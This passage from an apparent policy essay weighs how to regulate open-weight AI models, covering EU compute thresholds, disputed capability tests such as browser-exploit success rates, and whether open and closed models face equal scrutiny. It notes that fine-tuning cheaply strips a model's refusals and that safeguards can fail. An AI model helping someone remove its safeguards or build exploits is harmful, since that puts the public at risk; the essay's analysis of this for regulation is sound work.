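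Another problem is that someone can usually remove a model's refusals without taking on a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who fine-tunes a model normally takes on those duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, vastly more than it takes to remove refusals. The guidelines are stricter about compact versions, because a smaller variant of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). If Z.ai derived GLM-5.3-Flash from the larger model, the basic duties would apply to it, but no others.

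Compute is still useful for deciding which developers to ask for information. A developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider can often check whether the estimate is plausible, and measuring it doesn't require a dangerous experiment. No benchmark has all three advantages. They justify using compute to trigger notification and an initial check, but not treating a model below the threshold as safe.

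### Disputed tests

Capability tests measure the right thing, but evaluators disagree about the results. Virkkunen said models had become so advanced that assessing them was increasingly hard and took expertise and time. TVN24 reports that the Commission sent companies guidance on outside evaluations along with its requests for information.

A regulator with a fixed threshold wouldn't need to settle how far a model trails closed models, as it would with a relative trigger. CAISI's and DeepSeek's estimates of that gap for V4 Pro differed by about six months. The regulator would instead need to know, for example, whether and how often V4 Pro could build working browser exploits.

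A result near the limit can still be uncertain. On the exploit test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%. A limit of 13% would have separated them, although the difference could be chance. A regulator could set the limit well below the level it considers dangerous, or ask for more attempts when a score is close. Either would delay some harmless models, but that mistake is easier to correct than a wrongly approved open release.

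### Equal tests and unequal results

The same test would affect open and closed models differently. The developer of a closed model can pass with its filters and monitoring in place, while an open-weight developer has to show that its model is acceptable without them. If both models fail after release, only the closed one can be withdrawn. Supporters of open weights can object that such a rule will push companies towards closed models, even if its wording treats both kinds of model alike.

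MacCarthy rejects the related argument that testing open models is pointless because users can remove their safeguards. He replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning, or copy its abilities into another model through distillation, and that removable safeguards are still worth having. He is right that they prevent some accidents and casual misuse. But testing a model with its safeguards on still doesn't measure what determined attackers could do with it. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so such tests will become less informative as models grow.

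A better reply is that the rule should apply the same limit on harm to open and closed models, rather than the same laboratory procedure. In the earlier invented example, 38 of 1,000 attackers succeeded when they had only a closed model with its safeguards on, compared with 180 when they had a somewhat weaker open-weight model. A limit of 100 successful attacks would allow the closed model and block the open one. If the closed model's safeguards always failed, 200 attackers would succeed and the limit would block that model too. The developer of a closed model should therefore have to prove that its safeguards work before getting credit for them.

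Tse and colleagues broadly take this position and would set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. However, they would also adjust the scrutiny to a model's distance from the closed frontier. Models ahead of it would need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, models level with it would need standard tests, and those well below it would need only simplified ones. This is a sensible way to allocate testers' time, but "well below" needs a definition. A simplified evaluation that didn't include exploit-building could have missed what GLM-5.3 could do.

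### Developers in other countries

A national threshold binds a foreign developer only if the government can enforce it. The EU's law applies to Chinese companies that offer downloads in Europe, and the Commission has sent some of them questions. Fines are harder to collect from a company with no European assets. The open-source exemptions add to the difficulty, because an exempt foreign developer doesn't need a European representative whom officials could contact unless its model poses systemic risk.

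Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it is also in China's interest. A fixed threshold would be easier to agree on than a rule based on closeness to the frontier. American and Chinese officials could run the same test and compare the results, and neither side would have to reveal its best unreleased model or accept a rule that changes whenever the other makes progress.

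### What the gap still affects

Under a fixed ability threshold, the gap affects when a rule first covers an open-weight model, but not whether it does. In the earlier example of an index on which models become dangerous at 160 points, the best closed model would reach that level in 8 months, an open-weight model six months behind in 14, and one a year behind in 20. With the shorter lag, a regulator would have six months less to write the tests, hire people to run them and arrange for developers to submit their models.

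The gap can also help a regulator decide which models to test first. When a closed model shows a new dangerous capability, the open-weight developers closest behind it in that area are the most likely to reproduce it next, so a small evaluation unit could start with their models. If the measured lag were off by a few months, the unit would test some models in the wrong order, but it would still test them all.
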